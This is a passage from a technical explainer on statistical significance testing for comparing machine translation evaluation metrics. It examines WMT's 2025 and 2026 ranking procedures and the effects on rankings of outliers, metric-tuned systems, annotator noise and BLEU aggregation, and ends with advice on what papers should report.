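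The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons between metrics don't clearly meet either condition. When chance raises metric B's agreement with human judgments, A's lead over B shrinks while B's lead over C grows, so the two tests move in opposite directions. A variant by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence by dividing all the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. That sum is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for 990. Dividing by 2.9 would leave only the first p-value in the table significant.

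A permutation test can account for the dependence. In each shuffle, the program reassigns the scores at random among all 45 metrics and records the largest difference between any two. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Information retrieval researchers call this the randomized Tukey test. With five metrics of the kind just described, a difference must reach about 2.73 standard errors, compared with 2.81 under Bonferroni. The gap is larger when many metrics are variants of one another. But the method assumes that all the metrics are exchangeable, which is implausible for BLEU and a language model judge.

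Strict thresholds also need more shuffles. If the program adds one to the count and the total, reaching a p-value of 0.05/990 takes at least 19,799 shuffles. If it doesn't, a result of p = 0 after 1,000 shuffles seems to pass any correction. But a pair with a true p-value of 0.001 gives p = 0 in 37% of runs. With 14 systems, the PERM-SYSTEMS p-value can't fall below 0.00006 however many shuffles are run, so no difference, however large, could pass a Bonferroni correction for 990 pairs.

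No correction for multiple comparisons can fix p-values that were already too small. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, PERM-BOTH gave a p-value below 0.000001, which easily remains significant after correcting for 990 pairs, even though the gap could well be due to which systems took part.

### The WMT procedure in 2025

WMT once chose its winners with Williams' test. It now uses the following procedure, as Lavie and colleagues describe it for 2025:

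1. Compute each metric's agreement with the human scores for every language pair. The measure is soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) at the system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level.
2. Average the results, giving each language pair equal weight.
3. Compare every pair of metrics with PERM-BOTH, using up to 1,000 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05.
4. After each block of 100 shuffles, compute the p-value from all the shuffles so far, and stop if it is below 0.02 or above 0.50.
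5. Sort the metrics by score and assign ranks from the top down.

They mention no correction for multiple tests when describing the procedure. The 990 pairs also cover only one column of ranks. The main table has three columns, for the system level, the segment level and the average of the two. A second table ranks 38 metrics on the two language pairs without reference translations, which adds 703 pairs per column.

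Testing a difference between averages requires shuffling the scores within each of the 14 language pairs and then averaging the 14 shuffled differences. A metric with small leads in most language pairs can therefore have a significant lead on average, even if none of the small leads is significant alone. But the language pairs aren't independent, because large translation models usually appear in many of them, and a metric that overrates one model's style may do so in every language.

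The number of clusters depends partly on the breadth of the data. In 2021, WMT had only three language pairs, and eight metrics shared the top cluster, including chrF but not COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings. From 2023, WMT averaged the agreement scores themselves, so a metric's overall score no longer depended on which other metrics took part, although its rank still does. WMT used the same ranking method in 2024 and 2025.

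### Stopping after a hundred shuffles

Stopping early saves a great deal of computing time, because a pair of metrics with a very clear difference needs only the first 100 shuffles. With about 20 systems in each of 14 language pairs, a single shuffle requires 5,320 p-values for SPA. Without early stopping, 1,000 shuffles for 990 pairs of metrics would require about 5.3 billion p-values, which would take a few days even with Thompson and colleagues' faster method.

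The risk is that the first block may be misleading. Suppose a pair's true p-value, the one that unlimited shuffles would give, is 0.06. The difference should not count as significant. But if no more than one of the first 100 shuffles reaches the observed difference, the estimated p-value is 0.00 or 0.01, and the program stops and declares significance. The probability of that is

$$0.94^{100}+100\times0.06\times0.94^{99}=0.002+0.013=0.015$$

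So the first block alone gives the wrong answer about 1.5% of the time. Here are the figures for other p-values, together with the chance that a full run of 1,000 shuffles would give an estimate below 0.05:

| True p-value | First block ends below 0.02 | Full run ends below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8.7% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 3.7% | 48% |
| 0.06 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 0.08 | 0.2% | below 0.1% |

Early stopping is the smaller of the two problems. At a true p-value of 0.06, it raises the chance of a wrong conclusion from about 8% to about 9%. Averaged over all the p-values that occur when two metrics are equally good, it raises the false positive rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The low cutoff of 0.02 keeps the risk small. With a cutoff of 0.05, the first block would give a false significant result 28% of the time.

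The upper cutoff does almost no harm, because a pair whose true p-value is below 0.05 has practically no chance of having an estimated p-value above 0.50 after the first hundred shuffles.

Lavie and colleagues credit the rule to Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, who proposed early stopping for collecting human judgments in *Searching for a Higher Power in the Human Evaluation of MT* (2022). That is a different problem because new judgments change the data, while new shuffles only give a more precise estimate of the p-value for the data already collected. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of judgments, and stops at the first significant result, has a false positive rate of about 19%. Interim tests on human judgments therefore need stricter thresholds than a single test.

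Stopping the shuffles early makes the p-values less precise. A pair that stops after the first block with p = 0.00 could easily have a true p-value of 0.02. Readers can't apply a Bonferroni or Holm correction to WMT's stopped p-values afterwards, because 100 shuffles are too few to distinguish 0.01 from 0.00005. A corrected table would need new, much longer runs for the pairs that matter.

### How the ranks are assigned

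The last step turns 990 test results into one ranked list. The program gives the highest-scoring metric rank 1, which starts the first cluster. It then goes through the other metrics from highest to lowest score, assigning rank 1 until it reaches one that differs significantly from any metric already in the cluster. That metric gets rank 2 and starts a new cluster, and the process repeats.

Suppose there are three metrics and only A and C differ significantly:

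| Metric | Agreement | Differs significantly from | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | C | 1 |
| B | 0.78 | neither | 1 |
| C | 0.76 | A | 2 |

C drops a rank because it is worse than A, although the difference between C and B is not statistically significant. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and can put statistically indistinguishable metrics in different clusters.

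The ranks can also change even if the test results stay the same. If B scored 0.76 and C scored 0.78, with the same single significant difference, C would start the second cluster and B would join it, falling to rank 2 without being significantly worse than any other metric. Without A, B and C would share first place.

When metrics share a rank, no test found a significant difference between any two of them. Different ranks guarantee only that the first metric in the lower cluster differs significantly from at least one metric in the cluster above. In a table with 20 clusters, therefore, only 19 of the 990 pairs are guaranteed to differ significantly. The actual number is surely much higher, but it can't be worked out from the ranks.

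Letters would preserve more information than ranks. Statisticians often assign them so that two items share a letter if and only if the test did not separate them. In the example, A would get the letter a, B would get ab and C would get b, which shows that the test did not separate B from either A or C. With 45 metrics the letters become unwieldy, and a grid with one cell per pair is easier to read.

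### The 2025 rankings

These are some of the results for the 14 language pairs with references:

| Metric | System-level SPA | Rank | Segment-level accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 1 | 0.549 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| TASER-No-Ref | 0.833 | 2 | 0.499 | 16 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 3 | 0.533 | 9 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |
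| chrF | 0.789 | 4 | 0.554 | 2 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 5 | 0.551 | 4 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 9 | 0.539 | 8 |
| baseCOMET | 0.709 | 10 | 0.539 | 7 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 16 | 0.494 | 17 |

GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref share first place at the system level because their difference of 0.003 was not significant. Claude 4 and TASER-No-Ref, which have the same score to three decimals, form the second cluster. Whichever of them came first in the sorted list differs significantly from at least one of the two metrics in first place, but the other may not differ significantly from either. The ranks don't show whether Claude 4 or TASER-No-Ref came first in the list.

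The same caution applies to chrF and spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces. They are only 0.005 apart but have different ranks. The test may have separated these two, or it may have separated spBLEU only from DeepSeek V3, which has the top score in chrF's cluster, 0.797. Further down, two metrics at 0.600 and 0.576 share a rank, so a gap nearly five times as large was not significant there. The gap needed for significance therefore varies with how similar the two metrics' scores are.

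COMET-22 and baseCOMET have the same scores to three decimals at both the system and segment levels, but COMET-22 is one rank ahead at the system level and one rank behind at the segment level. Cluster boundaries therefore don't always mark differences large enough to matter.

A metric's rank is the number of its cluster, so GPT-4.1 has rank 18 at the segment level although 20 metrics are ahead of it. The system level has 20 clusters, while the segment level has 38, with 31 of the 45 metrics alone in their cluster. BERTScore is one rank below chrF, with a difference of 0.001 between them.

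The metric Sentinel-cand is deliberately given only the translation, without the source text or the reference. The organizers include it to detect evaluations that a metric can do well on for the wrong reasons. At the segment level, it ranks one cluster above GPT-4.1. That doesn't prove that the test found a significant difference between the two, because GPT-4.1's cluster starts with another metric, but it is a reason to be careful about what the segment-level ranking measures.

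If the system and segment scores count equally, TASER-Ref is alone in first place with an average of 0.698. YiSi-1, chrF and GEMBA-v2 share second, and GPT-4.1 is in the third cluster.

The order changes on the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai. GEMBA-v2, which prompts a smaller version of GPT-4.1, is alone in first place at the system level with 0.764, and the second cluster includes GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Seven metrics with scores from 0.696 to 0.716 share third. With only two language pairs, the tests produce 10 system-level clusters instead of 20, so third place is a much broader category here than in the main table.

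### WMT 2026

According to the 2026 conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the findings paper on metrics, by Lavie, Hanneman, Perrella and colleagues, has the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". A shared rank alone can't establish that a metric is competitive, because metrics also share a rank when there is too little data to separate them.

In WMT (2026), annotators still marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100, but they saw three translations of the same text on one screen. Scores from the same screen are probably related, since the annotator compares the three translations directly. A permutation test that swaps all the scores on a screen together would account for this, while PERM-BOTH treats every output as a separate unit.

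The number of comparisons may also grow. WMT automatically converted entries from its error-detection task into score-prediction entries unless a team opted out. A table of 60 metrics would have 1,770 pairs, almost 80% more than a table of 45.

WMT had not settled the evaluation details on its task page before the submission deadline. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's technical report on its translation models, lists the measures used in the final results. SPA remained the system-level measure, but pairwise difference Pearson replaced tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level. The new measure is a single Pearson correlation between human score differences and metric score differences over pairs of translations, so the size of a difference now counts and no tie threshold is needed.

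Tencent reproduces ten rows of the official results and adds its own metric, TransRubric, which asks a language model to list a translation's errors and then score it. The figures are averages over the eight translation directions that WMT asked teams to prioritize if they couldn't cover all 21. These are seven of the official rows, followed by TransRubric:

| Metric | Segment level | System level | Average |
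|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |

The strongest language models now lead at both the system and segment levels. In 2025 they led only at the system level, and chrF was far ahead of GPT-4.1 on single segments. Better models are one likely reason for the change, but the segment-level measure, the human scoring and the reference translations also changed, so comparing the two years doesn't show how much the models improved.

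These rows have no p-values or clusters. The three best official entries are 0.002 apart on average, less than the 0.003 gap that failed to separate GPT-4.1 from TASER-Ref in 2025. The measures differ, so this comparison can't replace a significance test, but without such a test the order of the three doesn't establish a ranking. That doubt applies much less to the lead over chrF, which is more than 0.08.

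Tencent concludes that TransRubric outperforms the other metrics. Its average is 0.002 higher than that of Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model it runs on in this comparison. It scored 0.008 higher at the segment level but 0.004 lower at the system level. The official entries were due on 2 August, before the human scores were complete, while Tencent published its comparison in November. *Hy-MT3* also states that all the metrics based on language models clearly beat conventional ones. But in the table, gemba-poly, which uses the older Llama 3.3 70B, scored below chrF, a conventional metric, at both levels.

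## What a significant result still leaves open: outliers, tuned systems and noisy human scores

Every test described so far reshuffles or resamples a single set of systems, inputs and human scores. If that set favors a metric for a reason other than chance, the resamples will favor it too, however many are drawn, and the p-value may be tiny. Detecting such a problem usually requires deliberately changing the data and repeating the comparison.

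### Outlier systems

Suppose five translation systems are close in quality and a sixth is terrible. These are invented system averages:

| System | X | Y | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 63 | 74 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 73 |
| C | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| D | 62 | 64 | 71 |
| E | 61 | 62 | 70 |
| F | 55 | 30 | 40 |

On the first five systems, X has a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the human scores and Y has 0.30. Adding system F raises X's correlation to 0.95 and Y's to 0.99, so both metrics look excellent and Y now leads. Almost 99% of the variance in the human scores comes from the distance between F and the rest. Y scores F 33 points below the average of the other five, while X scores it only 8 points below, so X's small errors among the good systems lower its correlation more.

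If one future system in six is as bad as F, Y will keep its higher Pearson correlation, so its lead isn't a false positive in the usual sense. But someone choosing among the five good systems is better off with X, which orders nine of their ten pairs correctly, while Y orders six. Kendall's tau is higher for X whether F is included (0.87 against 0.47) or excluded (0.80 against 0.20). Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) also limits the influence of an outlier, because it compares p-values, which lie between 0 and 1.

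In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed how much outlier systems matter in practice by recomputing the Pearson correlations from the 2019 WMT evaluation without them. In the table, YiSi-2 is a version of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | chrF | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh–English, all | 11 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.32 |
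| without outliers | 9 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| English–German, all | 22 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| without outliers | 20 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gujarati–English, all | 11 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.57 |
| without outliers | 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

For Kazakh–English, chrF correlates better with human judgments than BLEU does across all 11 systems, but clearly worse when the two outliers are removed. For English–German, YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from two bad systems. When Mathur and colleagues drew random subsets of ten English–German systems, every metric they examined had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the subset included the worst system.

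Their rule for finding outliers uses the median of the human averages, because an outlier hardly moves a median. With s for the human averages,

$$\mathrm{MAD}=1.483\times\operatorname{median}\bigl(|s-\operatorname{median}(s)|\bigr),\qquad z_i=\frac{s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)}{\mathrm{MAD}}$$

and system i is an outlier if z<sub>i</sub> is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median is 71.5 and the MAD is 2.2, so F has a z of −14 and no other system goes beyond 1.2. The ordinary method, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, gives F only −2.0. With six systems, that method can never give a value beyond 2.04, however bad the system is, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation too.

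The rule doesn't use the metric's scores, because a system that the metric badly misjudges would also stand out on a plot, and removing it would discard evidence against the metric. The rule can still remove such a system. For Gujarati–English, most metrics overrated the worst system, so leaving it out raised their correlations. Mathur and colleagues therefore don't want papers to report only the correlation without outliers.

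Removing outliers doesn't automatically make the comparison more trustworthy, because it may leave only a handful of similar systems, and correlations on such a set are very unstable. For German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but at −1 on the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. The Kazakh–English reversal therefore shows that the original result depended on two systems, but it's weak evidence that BLEU is the better metric.

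Recomputing the difference between the metrics with each system left out in turn, as the jackknife does, quickly shows whether one system determines the result. This check can miss a pair of bad systems, because leaving out either one keeps the other in the data, so the median rule is useful as well. Two separate humps in the bootstrapped differences are another hint. They often appear when one system determines the result, because with 14 systems about 35% of resamples leave out any given one.

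### Systems tuned on a metric

Developers often use a metric to build a translation system. They may train the system to score well on it, or generate several translations and output the one the metric scores highest. The system's score then rises faster than its quality, so the metric overrates the system. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favor systems that choose among candidate translations in this way.

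A metric can do badly in a comparison partly because it was good enough that people tuned their systems to it. Lavie and colleagues checked for this in the 2025 WMT data by recomputing SPA on systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
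| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

With the tuned systems removed, COMET-22 gained about 0.06 while chrF barely changed, so chrF's lead fell from 0.080 to 0.016. COMET-22 was three significance clusters below BERTScore on all systems, but on the smaller set it was slightly ahead and in the same cluster. No test on the full data could have revealed this, because every shuffle includes the tuned systems.

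Tuning probably explains much of the change, but not all of it. Command R7B lost 0.090 even though it is a small language model that few developers would have tuned a translation system on, so the smaller set must differ in other ways too. Sentinel-cand, which scores a translation without the source or the reference, gained the most. It's also an unlikely target for tuning, but it was trained on WMT human ratings and builds on the same language model as COMET-22. Systems tuned on one trained metric may well exploit scoring patterns that other trained metrics share.

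The right set of systems depends on the user. A company choosing among general-purpose language models should look at the second column. A team that used COMET in training shouldn't also use it to compare versions of its system, as Lavie and colleagues caution. The check is possible only if the data set records which metrics each developer used, and developers of commercial systems may not disclose this.

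In 2025, WMT used automatic metrics to help choose the roughly 20 systems per language pair that annotators scored. If the metrics wrongly give a good system low scores, annotators may never score it, and the mistake then doesn't count against any metric.

### Systems that differ mostly in one quality

The choice of systems can favor a metric even without tuning. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, split the human scores in five WMT data sets from 2023 and 2024 into scores for adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and scores for fluency errors. The variance of the system averages was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, so adequacy made up 75% of their sum. Ranking the systems by adequacy alone reproduced the overall human order for 96% of pairs, compared with 76% for fluency alone.

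Part of this imbalance may arise because annotators consider a wrong meaning worse than clumsy wording, and that part needs no correction. The rest comes from the choice of systems. To isolate that effect, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation within them. A heavier penalty for adequacy errors increases both, so it cancels out in the ratio. The ratio was still 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the systems differed much more in adequacy.

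They then built artificial systems from the existing translations. The first system received the most adequate translation of each source text, the second received the second most adequate, and so on. They built another group the same way, ranking the translations by fluency instead. On the original systems, CometKiwi-22 XXL had the highest pairwise accuracy of 13 metrics (0.889), and a version of MetricX that they trained came seventh (0.862). On the artificial systems, MetricX came third (0.833) and CometKiwi came seventh (0.805).

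The experiment shows that the mix of systems can reverse a clear lead, but not that MetricX is the better metric. No real system always produces the most adequate of a dozen translations, and Shayegh and colleagues say that the artificial set may not represent real situations. Some results changed less, such as the ranking of a metric trained only to predict fluency errors, which came last on the original systems and second to last on the artificial ones.

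### Noise in the human scores

The permutation tests never change the human table Z, but they account for some annotator error indirectly. If careless ratings make one metric look good on some inputs and bad on others, the differences between inputs grow, and PERM-INPUTS gives a larger p-value. However, the tests can't detect an error that is common to many inputs, such as an annotator's dislike of literal translations.

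In the invented tables from the first section, changing one of the twelve human ratings can reverse which metric wins. Humans gave system C a 7 on input 1. If a second annotator had given it a 3 instead, C's human average would be 3.67 rather than 5, below D's average of 4. Y would then have a system-level Kendall correlation of 1.00 and X would have 0.67, the reverse of the original result.

In 2025, WMT collected two independent ratings of each translation for 14 language pairs. The second set arrived too late for a complete analysis, so the main rankings use the first. Lavie and colleagues also report results with the second set as the standard, so readers can check whether a comparison holds with both sets.

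The two annotators agreed more for some languages than for others. Lavie and colleagues tested how well the second annotator's scores identified the translations that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, which is high only if most of the bad translations are identified with few false alarms. F1 was 98% for English–Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had produced the wrong variety of Arabic, but 24% for English–Estonian and 13% for English–Russian. A metric given the source text but not the translation also scored 13% for English–Russian.

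Random annotator error lowers every metric's correlation. Suppose two independent sets of human scores have a Pearson correlation of R with each other, and a metric has a correlation of ρ with the scores that unlimited annotators would give on average. If the annotators' errors are independent of each other and of the metric's, the metric's expected correlation with one set is

$$r\approx\rho\sqrt{R}$$

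If the human scores have a reliability R of 0.64, metrics with true correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 drop to 0.72 and 0.64. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 and becomes harder to detect. Averaging over a thousand inputs removes most of this random error from system averages, so the error mainly affects input-level comparisons.

The better metric correlates with the first annotator at 0.72, while a second annotator correlates with the first at only 0.64. The formula shows that this metric is also closer to the average opinion than a single annotator is. But the average of four annotators would be closer still, with a correlation of 0.94 with the average opinion, compared with 0.90 for the metric.

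Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, made this comparison on seven WMT test sets. They used one set of human scores as the standard and ranked the other human sets alongside the metrics. They kept only texts for which different people had produced each set, so that nobody's agreement with themselves could inflate the results. These are some of the SPA scores for English–German in 2023, where all four human sets come from the same detailed error-marking protocol:

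| Evaluator | SPA | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted language model) | 0.945 | 1 |
| Human set 3 | 0.935 | 1 |
| Human set 2 | 0.932 | 1 |
| xCOMET | 0.922 | 1 |
| Human set 4 | 0.889 | 2 |

The other three human sets differ by up to 0.046 in their agreement with set 1, the standard here. That is twice the gap between the two metrics. In this range, it's hard to say whether a higher score means better judgment or a closer match to the people who produced set 1. Proietti and colleagues mention a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers optimized it to match the raters themselves.

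They don't conclude that metrics have reached human level. This test set has only 145 texts, some of the annotation may be poor, and the translations may be too easy to rank. On English–Spanish in 2024, a metric that sees only the translation matched a human evaluator on SPA. Tie-calibrated accuracy also seems to favor metrics with continuous scores over humans, who give coarse ratings, such as whole numbers.

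With two ratings per output, the simplest check is to run the comparison on each set of ratings separately. If the leading metric changes, the p-value from either set means little. Otherwise, the average of the two sets is a better standard than either one. A program can also pick one of the two ratings at random for every output, recompute the difference and repeat this many times. If annotator identities are available, the program should pick whole annotators at random instead of individual ratings, because one person's ratings tend to err in the same direction.

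### Different data, different winners

In summarization, results failed to carry over between two datasets drawn from the same news corpus. Deutsch and colleagues ran the same tests on SummEval and the Bhandari data. On SummEval, QAEval and BERTScore did best at the system level. On the Bhandari data, the ROUGE variants did well, and S3, a metric trained to combine ROUGE with other features, significantly beat most of the other metrics.

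Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the cause is how each team chose its summaries, which is also how they explain the narrower intervals on the Bhandari data. That is plausible, but the data sets also differ in other ways. The SummEval annotators rated relevance, while the Bhandari annotators checked which pieces of a reference summary's content each summary contained, which is closer to what ROUGE counts. Deutsch and colleagues also used different versions of ROUGE on the two data sets. Separating these causes would require collecting both kinds of human score for the same summaries.

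In translation, the quality of the references can change which metrics do well. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which annotators ranked the human reference above every system with pairs in which they ranked it in the middle or lower. With the weaker references, system-level agreement was 0.163 lower for YiSi-1 and 0.152 lower for chrF, but 0.201 higher for Command R7B, which doesn't use a reference. The languages and systems also differed between the two groups, so the references may not explain the whole change, but the direction is as expected.

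The inputs may also be unusual. For 2025, WMT chose source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate. Annotators then scored only the half of them on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This saves effort because nearly identical translations reveal little about a metric. But PERM-INPUTS can only support a claim about new inputs chosen in the same way. As Thompson and colleagues note, permutations on one test set don't reflect how a metric would do in another domain, and trained metrics are known to be sensitive to changes of domain.

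The best check on a significant result is to repeat the test on a second data set. The two results should stay separate, because pooling them can hide a disagreement like the one between SummEval and the Bhandari data.

### Scores that are not averages

For BLEU and chrF, the test may not even examine the metric that people use. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, explain the difference with a simplified BLEU that divides the number of matching words m by the number of words w in the translation. Standard BLEU adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing:

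$$\frac{\sum_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}=\sum_j\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\cdot\frac{m_j}{w_j}$$

The right-hand side shows that this is an average of the segment scores in which long segments count more. The tests usually take the plain average, in which all segments count equally. The two can disagree about which system is better:

| System | Short segment | Long segment | Pooled | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
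| A | 8 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Real BLEU also counts longer word sequences. A single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence, so the sentence-level version needs a correction to avoid a score of zero.

Lavie and colleagues call averaging "technically incorrect" for BLEU and chrF but use it in SPA to save computing time. Averaging probably did little harm in 2025, when BLEU scored 0.770 with SPA and 0.767 with pairwise accuracy, which doesn't require averaging. This evidence is only indirect because the two measures also differ in other ways.

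Cavalin and colleagues report that BLEU averaged over segments agrees with humans much better than standard BLEU. That result is hard to trust because another of their results suggests an error in the calculation. They also computed standard BLEU on 1,000 resamples of each test set and averaged the scores, which should give nearly the same score as standard BLEU on the full set, but the two correlated at only 0.53. Their survey of 345 papers is more useful. Only one paper reported BLEU as an average over segments, so a test on averaged BLEU almost never applies to the scores in published tables.

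The bootstrap can avoid the problem if a program stores the counts for every output, then redraws the inputs and pools their counts for each resample. The permutation tests within SPA can also pool the counts again each time they swap translations between two systems. Swapping scores input by input between BLEU and a metric such as COMET doesn't work, because word counts can't be pooled with COMET scores. PERM-SYSTEMS does work, because it standardizes both metrics' system scores and then swaps them one whole system at a time, so it can use the usual BLEU score.

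### What to report

A reader can judge a claim that one metric beats another only if the paper states the following:

- **Level:** system or input, and how the scores were grouped if the paper says "segment-level".
- **Agreement measure:** for example Pearson's r or SPA, with a note on whether the authors chose it before seeing the results.
- **Test and unit:** for a permutation test, whether it swapped inputs, systems or single outputs. For a bootstrap, which of these it redrew.
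- **Resamples:** how many, and any rule for stopping early.
- **Sidedness:** one-sided or two-sided, and for a one-sided test, when the authors chose the direction.
- **Correction:** the method and the number of comparisons it covers, including those the paper doesn't show.
- **Size of the data:** the number of systems and the number of inputs separately, plus the number of human ratings per output.
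- **Size of the difference:** both agreement scores, the gap between them and an interval for the gap.
- **Checks on the data:** the result without outliers and without systems tuned on either metric, and how the authors combined segment scores for BLEU or chrF.

All of this fits into a few sentences. With invented results, a report might read:

> At the system level, X has a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the human scores and Y has 0.80, a difference of 0.10 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.37, from resampling the systems). The difference is not significant (PERM-SYSTEMS, all 16,384 outcomes, two-sided p = 0.26, one planned comparison). The data cover 14 systems and 1,315 inputs, with one human rating per output. Without the one outlier system, the difference is 0.04. No system is known to have used either metric in training.
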